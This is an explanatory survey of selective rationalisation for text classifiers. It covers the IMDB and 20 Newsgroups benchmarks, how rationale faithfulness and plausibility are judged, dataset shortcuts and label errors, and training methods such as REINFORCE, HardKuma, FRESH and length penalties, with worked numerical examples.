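# Selective rationalisation in text classification: the IMDB and 20 Newsgroups benchmarks and how rationale quality is judged

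## The task and the two datasets

Selective rationalisation is a way of building text classifiers so that each prediction comes with the words used to make it. A text classifier assigns a label to a document, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a message. In selective rationalisation, a selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor assigns the label using only those words. The selected words form the rationale, which the model shows to the user as the basis for its prediction.

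Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design because neural networks had become more accurate but it was hard to see how they reached their results, a serious drawback in fields such as medicine. They tested it on beer reviews and on questions from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Later researchers applied it to other datasets, including the IMDB film reviews and the 20 Newsgroups posts. Both datasets are older than the method, and neither was built for judging explanations.

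### The two-step model

A text of *l* words is a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_l), where each xᵢ is a vector representing one word. The selector maps x to a mask z = (z₁, …, z_l), with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it removes. The rationale is z⊙x, where ⊙ multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry, so removed words become zero vectors. The predictor f computes the label from the rationale, so the model's output is f(z⊙x).

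For example, the one-sentence review "The cast is fine but the plot is dull and far too long" has 13 words and a negative label. If the selector keeps "dull" and "far too long", the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1, and the rationale ratio, the share of words kept, is 4 out of 13, or 31%. The predictor has to predict "negative" from those four words and doesn't receive "fine", the only praise in the sentence.

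Lei and colleagues want a rationale to be short and sufficient. It is sufficient if f(z⊙x) is nearly the same as the prediction from the full text. A mask of all ones is trivially sufficient, but it explains nothing because it keeps every word. They also prefer phrases to scattered words, a property known as contiguity. In the example, the mask switches between 0 and 1 three times. Keeping the word "and" as well would produce one unbroken span with a single switch, but would raise the ratio to 38%.

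The training data contain only texts and their labels, so nothing marks "dull" as the right word to pick. A sentence of 13 words has 8,192 possible masks, and the selector learns only from whether the predictor gets the label right and from a penalty on long or broken selections. Because each mask entry is either 0 or 1, the usual way of training a neural network by small adjustments does not apply directly, and researchers have devised several workarounds.

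Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list three uses for a selection such as these four words. A person affected by a decision can dispute it, either by pointing to words that the model wrongly ignored or by arguing that the selected words do not support the outcome. A developer can tell whether an error came from the selector or the predictor. If the model calls the sample review positive after selecting "fine", the selector chose the wrong words; if it does so after selecting "dull" and "far too long", the predictor is at fault. A user who does not know the right answer can trust the model more or less depending on whether it selected sensible words. All three uses assume that the selected words determined the prediction.

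### How it differs from explaining a finished classifier

The more common approach leaves the classifier as it is and explains its predictions afterwards. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a prediction, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model may use only a fixed number of words, and those words and their weights are the explanation. For the sample review, LIME would compare the probability of "negative" in copies with and without each word, such as "dull" or "cast".

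LIME uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. But its explanation comes from a linear approximation of the classifier, which itself uses the whole text to make its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well LIME's explanations match the classifier on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers restricted to at most ten words per text so that they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They concede that where a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text in question, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

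Selective rationalisation avoids the stand-in by selecting the rationale before making a prediction. The predictor receives only the rationale, so it cannot use any other words. The drawbacks are that selection has to be part of the classifier and the predictor has less text to work with.

### Rationale, faithfulness and plausibility

The word "rationale" came into this field from data annotation. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues had people highlight the passages that justified a text's label, called these passages rationales, and trained a classifier on both the highlights and the labels. Lei and colleagues kept the word for passages that a model selects, and stressed that their model is trained without human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" because "rationalisation" attributes a human intention to the selection that the model may not have, but "rationale" remains more common.

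Rationales are judged by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale describes the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale looks to people, and researchers usually measure it by overlap with words that humans have highlighted. A rationale can meet one standard and fail the other. "Dull" and "far too long" would convince most readers as a rationale for labelling a review negative, even if the model had based its prediction on something else. A rationale consisting of punctuation marks would convince nobody, but it might describe exactly what the predictor used.

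Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers accept a rationale as faithful if the selected text was provably the only input to the predictor. Every model of the form f(z⊙x) passes this test by construction. But the test is narrower than the definition because it covers only the predictor. The selector takes all 13 words as input, and the rationale does not explain why it selected the four it did.

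### IMDB

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database. They labelled the reviews using the reviewers' ratings on a scale of one to ten, counting four stars or fewer as negative and seven or more as positive, and left out everything in between. Half the reviews are positive and half negative, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. There are 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The dataset's README, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, lists a further 50,000 reviews without labels.

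IMDB has no separate development set for choosing settings before the final test, so researchers take one from the training half. In *Interactive Rationale Extraction for Text Classification*, which tests on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups, Dai, Kim and Goebel set aside 5,000 reviews at random and trained on the other 20,000. They also cut every review off at 200 words, so longer reviews lost their endings, including any verdict given there.

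IMDB, which has 50,000 reviews, is easy to confuse with Pang and Lee's older corpus of 2,000 film reviews, which papers on rationales often call "Movies". Both have positive and negative labels, but only "Movies" has human highlights. A score for overlap with human highlights on "film reviews" therefore normally refers to "Movies", even when the accuracy beside it refers to IMDB.

Maas and colleagues built IMDB partly because of a fault in the smaller "Movies" corpus, where 1,299 of the 2,000 reviews share their film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 have the same label on all of them. Maas and colleagues found that, in the standard training and test split, about half of the test reviews had a counterpart in the training portion with the same film and the same label. A classifier could therefore do well by remembering that reviews naming a certain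 character tend to be negative. They limited IMDB to 30 reviews per film and put no film in both halves, so a title or character's name learned in training is of little help on the test half.

This does not remove every shortcut. Actors and directors work on more than one film, and a name can be associated with mostly one label across a whole career. Reviewers may also write their score into the review, in phrases such as "3 out of 10". Such a phrase almost gives away the label, which is derived from the star rating. Maas and colleagues describe no step for removing these phrases. If a selector picked "3 out of 10", the rationale would be short, unbroken, sufficient and, in the accepted sense, faithful, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what was wrong with the film.

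In most reviews, individual words provide much of the evidence for the label. In 2011, Maas and colleagues trained a linear classifier using only which words occur in each review, not their order, and it reached 87.8% accuracy on the IMDB test half. Because so many words indicate the same label, quite different selections from one review can support the right label.

### 20 Newsgroups

Newsgroups were public discussion boards on Usenet, a network that predates the web. Ken Lang probably collected the roughly 20,000 posts for a 1995 paper on filtering news, according to *Working With Text Data*, part of the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. The version in general use today has 18,846 posts, with 11,314 for training and 7,532 for testing. The posts are split by date, with the later ones used for testing, according to scikit-learn's *Real world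 datasets*.

Each post is labelled with the group in which it appeared. Some of the 20 groups are much more closely related than others. Five deal with computing, including one for IBM PC hardware and another for Mac hardware, and three concern religion or atheism. Others, such as motorcycles, medicine and the politics of the Middle East, have few closely related groups. Dai and colleagues count between 251 and 399 test posts per group, so a classifier that always predicted the largest group would be right about 5% of the time. The full collection has no human highlights, though Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, had experts mark words in 100 posts from each of the medicine and electronics groups.

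The larger problem with this dataset is the text around each message. A raw post begins with header lines that give details such as the sender and the host computer. It often quotes the post it answers, and it may end with a signature. An example in the scikit-learn documentation shows how much a classifier can draw from this material. It uses four groups (atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space) and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that scores each word by how often it occurs in each group. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over the four groups.

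| Headers, signatures and quotations | F1 |
|---|---|
| left in | 0.882 |
| removed from the test posts only | 0.773 |
| removed from the training and test posts | 0.770 |

Almost all of the loss comes at the first step. Retraining on clean posts does not recover it, which suggests that this classifier can reach only about 0.77 from the messages themselves. The cues that scikit-learn lists have little to do with topic: how often certain header lines appear, whether the sender belongs to a university, how often people in a group quote earlier posts (each quotation opens with a standard phrase containing the word "article"), and the names and e-mail addresses of people who were posting at the time.

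Ribeiro and colleagues found the same fault while explaining individual predictions. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which are from the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

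To test whether the 94% accuracy would hold outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier scored 57.3% on these pages, not far above chance. They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup test posts, at 88.6%, but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favoured the first classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had no training in machine learning but could mostly pick the better classifier once they saw the explanations.

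In selective rationalisation, training on the raw posts would reward a selector for picking "Posting" wherever it occurs, because that word alone nearly determines the label. This rationale would be useful to a user because it shows that the model does not rely on religious content at all, but a score based on overlap with human highlights would count it as a failure. Low plausibility can be a symptom of bad data, and training a selector to produce more plausible rationales could hide the problem without fixing the data.

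The usual advice is to strip the headers, signatures and quotations, but not every published result is based on stripped posts. Scikit-learn's loading function keeps them by default, and the library's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* describes the stripping rules as simple heuristics that are neither perfect nor standard. One copy of the dataset on Hugging Face comes with the material already removed. Accuracy figures for "20 Newsgroups" in two papers can therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty. Dai and colleagues, for instance, cut each post off at 80 words and don't mention stripping in their description of the data. If the headers were still there, they would take up a good part of those 80 words.

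Some studies also use only a few of the 20 groups. An example comes from a dispute over attention, a model component that gives each word a weight and combines the words according to those weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that researchers were wrong to read the weights as explanations, because very different weights could often be found that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this test means little if the model does not need its attention component. To check whether it did, they froze the weights so that every word counted equally, retrained the models, and compared the F1 scores.

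| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital discharge summaries | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (single sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the newsgroups task, the score fell by 0.008, or roughly three more mistakes on a test set of 334 posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news tasks from the rest of their study, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the Stanford sentences as a borderline case and IMDB as a usable one.

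The task they dropped was telling baseball posts from hockey posts, with 1,426 training posts. Their result does not carry over to the 20-way problem. Posts about the two sports presumably differ in many words (teams, players, equipment, rules), so a model can average over everything and still be right. With that much evidence, a selector could also pick almost any handful of content words and keep its accuracy, so high accuracy from a short rationale would be weak evidence that the selection was good. Telling IBM hardware from Mac hardware probably depends on fewer words, so the choice of words should matter more there.

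### Wrong labels

Some labels in both test sets are wrong or doubtful. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known test sets for label errors in two stages. First they trained a classifier and flagged the items on which its predictions disagreed most strongly with the given label. Then they showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk and counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

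A classifier flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews as possibly mislabelled, and human checkers confirmed 725 label errors, a rate of 2.90%. In 20 Newsgroups it flagged 93 of the 7,532 test posts, and the checkers confirmed 82, or 1.09%. Both rates are lower bounds because no one checked the unflagged items.

Not all of these cases are clear errors. Among the 725 IMDB reviews, a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173, about 0.7% of the test set. For the other 552, no answer had a majority. The IMDB label is based on the reviewer's star rating, and some reviewers give a film seven stars but criticise it at length. Of the 82 newsgroup posts, 22 clearly belonged to another group and 12 fitted two groups equally well. The workers found neither label right for five posts and did not agree on the remaining 43.

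Errors on this scale will not overturn a large difference between two models, but a half-point gap on IMDB is smaller than the share of reviews that readers place in the opposite class. In image recognition, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse against the corrected labels, but they did not repeat that comparison on text. The 173 reversed reviews are a special case for rationales because most readers find that their words support the opposite label. When a model agrees with the official label on one of these reviews, it has either made an error that happened to match the label or used something in the text that those readers did not.

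## How a selector learns without being shown the right words

With no highlights to learn from, a selector has to learn by trial and error, using a loss to score each attempt. Most later methods still broadly follow the loss that Lei and colleagues wrote. It is difficult to minimise because the choice to keep or drop a word is binary, and because the selector and predictor depend on each other while both are still untrained.

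### The training loss

For one text, the loss is

loss = prediction loss + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of mask switches)

The prediction loss measures how far the predictor's output is from the correct label. In classification it is normally the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. It is 0 when p is 1, and 0.69 when the predictor splits its probability evenly between two labels. Lei and colleagues used the squared error instead because their beer reviews had ratings on a scale. In both versions, training favours rationales that lead the predictor to the correct label, rather than to the output a model would give from the full text.

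The λ₁ term penalises every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between 0 and 1 in the mask, which favours phrases over scattered words. Researchers choose both weights before training.

The sample review is "The cast is fine but the plot is dull and far too long". Suppose the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when it receives "dull" and "far too long", and 0.8 when it receives only "dull". With λ₂ at 0.005, the losses are as follows.

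| | "dull" and "far too long" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Selected words | 4 | 1 |
| Mask switches | 3 | 2 |
| Total loss with λ₁ = 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.243 |
| Total loss with λ₁ = 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.283 |

The objective favours the four-word rationale at the lower λ₁ and "dull" at the higher one, and the switch happens at about 0.038. The review and the predictor are the same throughout, so the rationale is shorter only because the researcher set a higher λ₁. It doesn't mean that the film's length matters less to the prediction.

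The λ₂ term can also bring in words that contribute nothing to the prediction. Adding "and" to the four words closes the gap between "dull" and "far", which adds λ₁ to the penalty and removes 2λ₂. With the weights 0.01 and 0.005, these changes cancel exactly, so the loss stays the same if the probability stays at 0.9. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Closing a gap then removes 4λ₁, while each word used to fill it adds λ₁, so filling any gap of up to three words lowers the penalty, whatever the words are.

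Because the λ₁ term counts words, the same weight penalises rationales more heavily in longer texts when they cover the same share of the words. If λ₁ is 0.02, a rationale covering 20% of a 200-word film review (40 words) adds 0.8 to the loss, even if the predictor makes no error. Selecting no words and giving each class a probability of 0.5 produces a total loss of only 0.69, so the best solution would be to select nothing. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) observed this kind of collapse in two jointly trained models, which tended to select either the complete text or none of it. They also needed a fairly extensive search over λ₁ and λ₂ to get good results from the model of Lei and colleagues.

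### Why a hard mask blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the gradient measures how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

A selector gives each word a probability of selection, say 0.62 for "dull", and a threshold or a random draw turns that probability into a 1 or a 0. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability to 0.63, a threshold of 0.5 still produces a 1. The predictor receives the same words, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The mask changes only at the threshold, where it jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient doesn't exist. The predictor's parameters don't have this problem, because its output varies smoothly with them for any given rationale.

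Lei and colleagues therefore treated the mask as a random draw and minimised the average loss over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities. This average changes smoothly when a probability moves from 0.62 to 0.63. But computing it exactly requires running the predictor on every mask, and a 200-word review has more than 10⁶⁰ of them.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the average loss from a few random masks. The average loss is the sum over all masks of p(z|x) · loss(z), where p(z|x) is the probability that the selector draws mask z for text x. The gradient of p(z|x) equals p(z|x) times the gradient of its logarithm, so

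gradient of the average loss = average of [loss(z) · gradient of log p(z|x)]

The right-hand side is again an average over masks drawn from the selector, so we can estimate it during training by drawing a few masks, running the predictor on each, and averaging the results. This does not require a gradient through the mask itself.

The REINFORCE estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose a selector chooses only between the two rationales in the table, with equal probability and λ₁ at 0.01, and a single score s raises the probability of the four-word rationale. The exact gradient with respect to s is −0.021, so training should increase s. The estimate is +0.080 if the selector draws the four-word rationale and −0.122 if it draws "dull". These average −0.021, but each is roughly four to six times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign, so drawing the better rationale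 makes it less likely next time.

A standard remedy is to subtract the average loss, here 0.202, before multiplying. Both draws then give −0.021. They agree exactly only because the example has just two masks. In a real text the whole mask gets a single loss, so if a successful mask contains both "dull" and "cast", the estimate raises the probability of both words. Only many more draws can separate the effects of the two words. Lei and colleagues described this kind of variance reduction as a way to make their training more stable.

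One kind of selector decides on each word independently, given the text. Another goes through the text in order and takes its earlier choices into account, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. In a comparison of the two, the sequential selector generally learned faster, but both reached similar results.

### HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoided REINFORCE by replacing the yes-or-no draw with a distribution called HardKuma. It can produce exact zeros, exact ones and values in between. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the mask value comes from four steps:

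1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). This turns u into a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on a and b.
3. Stretch the result with t = −0.1 + 1.2k, so that it can fall anywhere between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Clamp it: values of t below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

With a and b both set to 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.58 for both t and the mask value, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and a mask value of 1.

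All the randomness is now in u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a fixed u, the mask value varies smoothly with a and b as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so an ordinary gradient can pass from the prediction loss back to the selector. A word whose mask value is clamped to 0 or 1 passes no gradient from the prediction loss on that draw, but it may on the next.

The method needs fractional mask values to work. With a and b at 0.5, the mask value is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws, exactly 1 in about 21%, and fractional in about 64%. Training can change a and b to make values near 0 or 1 more likely, but fractions remain possible. At test time, the model of Bastings and colleagues picks the most probable of three outcomes for each word, which are 0, 1 or a fraction. If a fraction is most probable, the model uses an average value, and the predictor receives a weakened version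 of the word's vector. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero value as selected, so a reader of the highlighted text can't tell a word with a mask value of 1 from one with a value of 0.4.

### Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax

A different workaround keeps the hard mask when the model makes a prediction and swaps in a smooth substitute only when it computes gradients. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use it on IMDB. Their selector gives each word a score Z₁ for keeping it and a score Z₀ for dropping it. The method adds random noise to each, G₁ and G₀, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and computes

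S₁ = exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ) / [exp((Z₀ + G₀)/τ) + exp((Z₁ + G₁)/τ)]

The number τ is called the temperature. The mask entry is 1 if S₁ is above one half and 0 otherwise. Adding Gumbel noise to a word's two scores and taking the larger total selects the word with exactly the probability that the scores imply. The method computes the gradient as if the predictor had received S₁ instead of the rounded value, which is why it is called "straight-through".

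Suppose the noisy total for keeping "dull" is 0.7 higher than the total for dropping it. The mask entry is 1 at every temperature, but the gradient that reaches the selector varies greatly with temperature.

| Temperature τ | S₁ | Change in S₁ per unit of Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

At a temperature of 5, S₁ approximates the mask entry of 1 poorly, but every word with a moderate score gets a small, steady gradient. At 0.1, S₁ matches the entry almost perfectly, but "dull" gets hardly any gradient. A word whose two totals are exactly equal would get 2.5, nearly 300 times as much. Training then depends on whichever words are borderline, and the estimates become erratic. Dai and Goebel start at 5 and lower the temperature exponentially to 0.1 during training.

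The straight-through gradient is computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction, so it is biased, meaning that it can be wrong even on average. Bastings and colleagues chose HardKuma partly to avoid such estimators. REINFORCE is unbiased but very noisy, and in practice its noise has been a bigger obstacle than the straight-through gradient's bias.

### FRESH: training the two parts separately

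Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by never sending a gradient through the mask. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), splits the work among three models, all of which can build on BERT, a transformer network pretrained on large amounts of text.

A support model first learns to classify the full texts. It is used only to score each word's importance, for example from its attention weights or from the gradient of its output with respect to the word. An extractor then turns the scores into a mask, keeping either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total. Finally, a new classifier, the predictor, trains from scratch on the extracted words alone.

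The choice between separate words and a span matters even in the sample review. With k at 4, an extractor that can choose separate words can keep "dull", "far", "too" and "long". No four-word span contains both "dull" and "long", so an unbroken rationale must leave out one of them unless k is larger.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything, but here the weights only determine which words go to the final classifier. Because that classifier receives nothing else, the rationale is faithful in the accepted sense however poor the scores are. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the scores. This didn't improve on using the scores directly, but it allows human highlights, where they exist, to be added to the training data.

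Separate training was much more stable. On single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Jain and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points and kept 20% of the words. F1 scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 for Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model, and from 0.80 to 0.82 for the separately trained FRESH with attention scores. The best joint run beat FRESH, but a researcher who trained the joint model only once could have got a nearly useless classifier.

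Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH still can't readily tell a user why the extractor chose a particular rationale.

### Fixing the length

Penalising each selected word does not directly control the rationale's length. Researchers have to train with one value of λ₁, see how many words the selector keeps, and try again with another. Jain and colleagues had to repeat this search whenever they changed the desired length. They altered the penalty so that it applies only to the amount by which the share of selected words exceeds a limit.

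Dai and Goebel penalise the squared distance between the number of selected words and a target, so the penalty applies to rationales that are too short as well as too long. Other methods, such as the one in Hu and Yu's *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (2024), use the absolute distance between the share of words selected and a target share.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derived a length term from information theory. The information bottleneck is the principle that a good summary retains as little information as possible about the original and as much as possible about the thing to be predicted. Applied to masks, it leads to the loss

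prediction loss + β · Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

Here θⱼ is the probability that the selector keeps unit j, π is a fixed prior probability such as 0.3, and β is a weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a unit with selection probability θ, it equals θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π)). Paranjape and colleagues used whole sentences as units in their experiments, but the formula also works for words.

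The table compares these length terms, before weighting, for three rationales from the 13-word review. The target is 30%, or 3.9 words. The information bottleneck term is calculated for a selector that is certain about every word.

| Length term | "dull" | "dull" and "far too long" | All 13 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Share above the limit | 0 | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| Squared distance to the target | 8.41 | 0.01 | 82.81 |
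| Information bottleneck | 5.48 | 8.03 | 15.65 |

Only the squared-distance term is lower for four words than for one. With a limit, the length term does not penalise the selector for stopping at "dull", so it has reason to add words only if they improve the prediction. The information-bottleneck term reaches its minimum, zero, when the selector gives every word the same probability, 0.3. Being certain to keep a word adds 1.20 to the term, and being certain to drop one adds 0.36, so the selector should move towards certainty only where this improves the prediction enough to offset the increase. The term controls average length across the training texts. At test time, the model keeps the share π of sentences with the highest probabilities.

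The choice of length term also affects the predictor. Paranjape and colleagues compared three of these terms on the "Movies" reviews, keeping the share of text selected at test time the same. The classification F1 was 78.6 with the plain penalty, 81.8 with the limit and 84.0 with the information bottleneck. They conclude that a plain penalty favours short rationales too strongly, which reduces accuracy.

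Bastings and colleagues instead let the weight on the length term change during training. The probability that a HardKuma value is exactly 0 has a simple formula, so they could compute the expected number of selected words without drawing any masks. The weight increased while this number was above the target and decreased while it was below. Their model selected the share of text that they specified. When they tried the same scheme with REINFORCE, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

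*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) limits the length of the rationale with a constraint instead of a penalty. Its selector gives each word a score sᵢ and each pair of neighbouring words a bonus r if both are selected. The mask z maximises Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ r zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², subject to every zᵢ lying between 0 and 1 and their sum not exceeding a budget B. The bonus encourages unbroken phrases. The squared term makes the mask change gradually with the scores, which allows exact gradients, yet the mask still tends to contain many exact zeros. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same text always gives the same mask.

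The budget limits the sum of the mask values, which can be smaller than the number of words selected. In an example with a budget of 3 and no bonus, the scores are 1.6 for "dull", 1.1 for "long", 0.9 for "far", 0.7 for "too", 0.5 for "fine" and negative for all other words. The resulting mask values are 1 for "dull", 0.8 for "long", 0.6 for "far", 0.4 for "too" and 0.2 for "fine". These add up to 3, but five words reach the predictor, including "fine", the only word of praise. SPECTRA thus shares HardKuma's weakness that it can select words partly.

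Any method that enforces a fixed target may select some words only to meet it. A reviewer may give a verdict in one phrase or spread it over ten paragraphs, but a target of 20% (the setting Guerreiro and Martins used on IMDB) requires the same share of the text in both cases.

### Why joint training gets stuck

Training the selector and predictor together creates a second problem, which better gradients don't solve. The predictor learns only from the words the selector picks, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does with them. If the early selections are poor, the predictor adapts to them and does worse on better words, because it has never received any. Training therefore doesn't push the selector towards those better words.

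Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking and illustrate it with a two-sentence text where sentence 1 is more informative. The selector picks one sentence, and the predictor is fitted to one of them. Their example gives these losses.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
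| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But if training begins with both parts on sentence 2, the loss is 2. It rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor switches. Neither part can lower the loss by switching alone, so in game theory this position is a Nash equilibrium.

Changing the selection gradually doesn't help either. Suppose the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, and the predictor adapts as well as it can. The loss is then the smaller of 20 − 19p (fitted to sentence 1) and 2 + 8p (fitted to sentence 2). It rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A training method that only takes steps that lower the loss will therefore stay at p = 0 if it starts there.

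Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight-line function of the selection probabilities. The loss with the best predictor is the minimum of many such lines, so it is always concave. It bulges upwards and has its low points at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice. The theorem is about the loss itself, so it applies whether the gradients come from REINFORCE, HardKuma or Gumbel-Softmax.

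To test this effect, Yu and colleagues biased the start of training on beer reviews, where the first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone, then trained the complete model to predict the rating for aroma. Only 0.5% of the test reviews have their human-marked evidence for aroma in the first sentence. After 10 rounds of this pretraining, the standard model still recovered, picking the first sentence in 14.5% of reviews. After 20 rounds, it picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews, and in every review when the target was the rating for palate. Accuracy on aroma fell only from 82.6% to 76.8%.

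In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues left the predictor's starting point unchanged and added a weak clue to the data. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label in a set proportion of cases. When the proportion was 70%, the model picked the first sentence in 12.6% of reviews and its accuracy on aroma was 84.7%. At 80%, it picked the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews and its accuracy was 83.3%. The rationales had become almost entirely wrong, but accuracy had fallen by 1.4 points, which a researcher watching only the accuracy could easily put down to chance.

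Both set-ups are artificial, but Yu and colleagues also saw signs of interlocking in ordinary training. For the first seven rounds, a standard model trained on aroma or palate picked sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of the reviews. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer tend to agree, so these sentences predict the label fairly well. Film reviews seem likely to cause the same problem, since a reviewer who dislikes the plot often dislikes the acting too.

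To reduce interlocking, Yu and colleagues propose A2R, which adds a second predictor during training. This predictor receives every word, weighted by attention, so it still has access to the words outside the rationale. A2R reduced the problem in most of their tests, but after 20 rounds of rigged pretraining on the palate aspect, it still picked the first sentence in 97% of reviews. FRESH avoids interlocking more simply because its final classifier has no influence on the selection, but this also means the selection can't improve based on which words help the classifier.

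### Pretrained transformers

Most methods up to this point used small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Replacing these with a larger pretrained model made the rationales worse, though it should have improved them. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well rationales for beer aroma overlapped with human highlights. The basic joint model had an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. Three more elaborate joint methods also lost 10 to 15 points when BERT replaced the one-layer network.

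Yuan and Yu trace the loss to the way a transformer builds its word vectors. In every layer, each word's vector takes in information from all the other words. After many layers, the vectors for "dull" and "the" both carry much of the meaning of the whole sentence, so a selector that works from these vectors has little to distinguish the two words. To check this, Yuan and Yu measured how much the vectors within a text differ from one another at each layer of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The vectors differed much less in the final layer than in the others.

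They also counted how often a model predicted the right label from a nearly meaningless rationale, defined as one that contains at most 20% of the human-marked words and in which at least 30% of the words are punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. With BERT this happened in 47.7% of test texts. That figure probably overstates the problem, because 30% is a low threshold. The sample review would meet it, with two articles and two conjunctions among its 13 words. When Yuan and Yu raised the threshold to 50%, the rate dropped to 12.4%.

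Yuan and Yu's method, PLMR, divides one pretrained model in two. The earlier layers, where the word vectors are still distinct, are the selector and discard irrelevant words in stages. The later layers are the predictor, with help from the full text during training only. Yuan and Yu report F1 gains of up to 9 points over methods that use recurrent networks and up to 17 points over earlier methods that use pretrained models. PLMR changes both the selector and the predictor, so we can't tell from these gains alone how much of the trouble came from similar word vectors.

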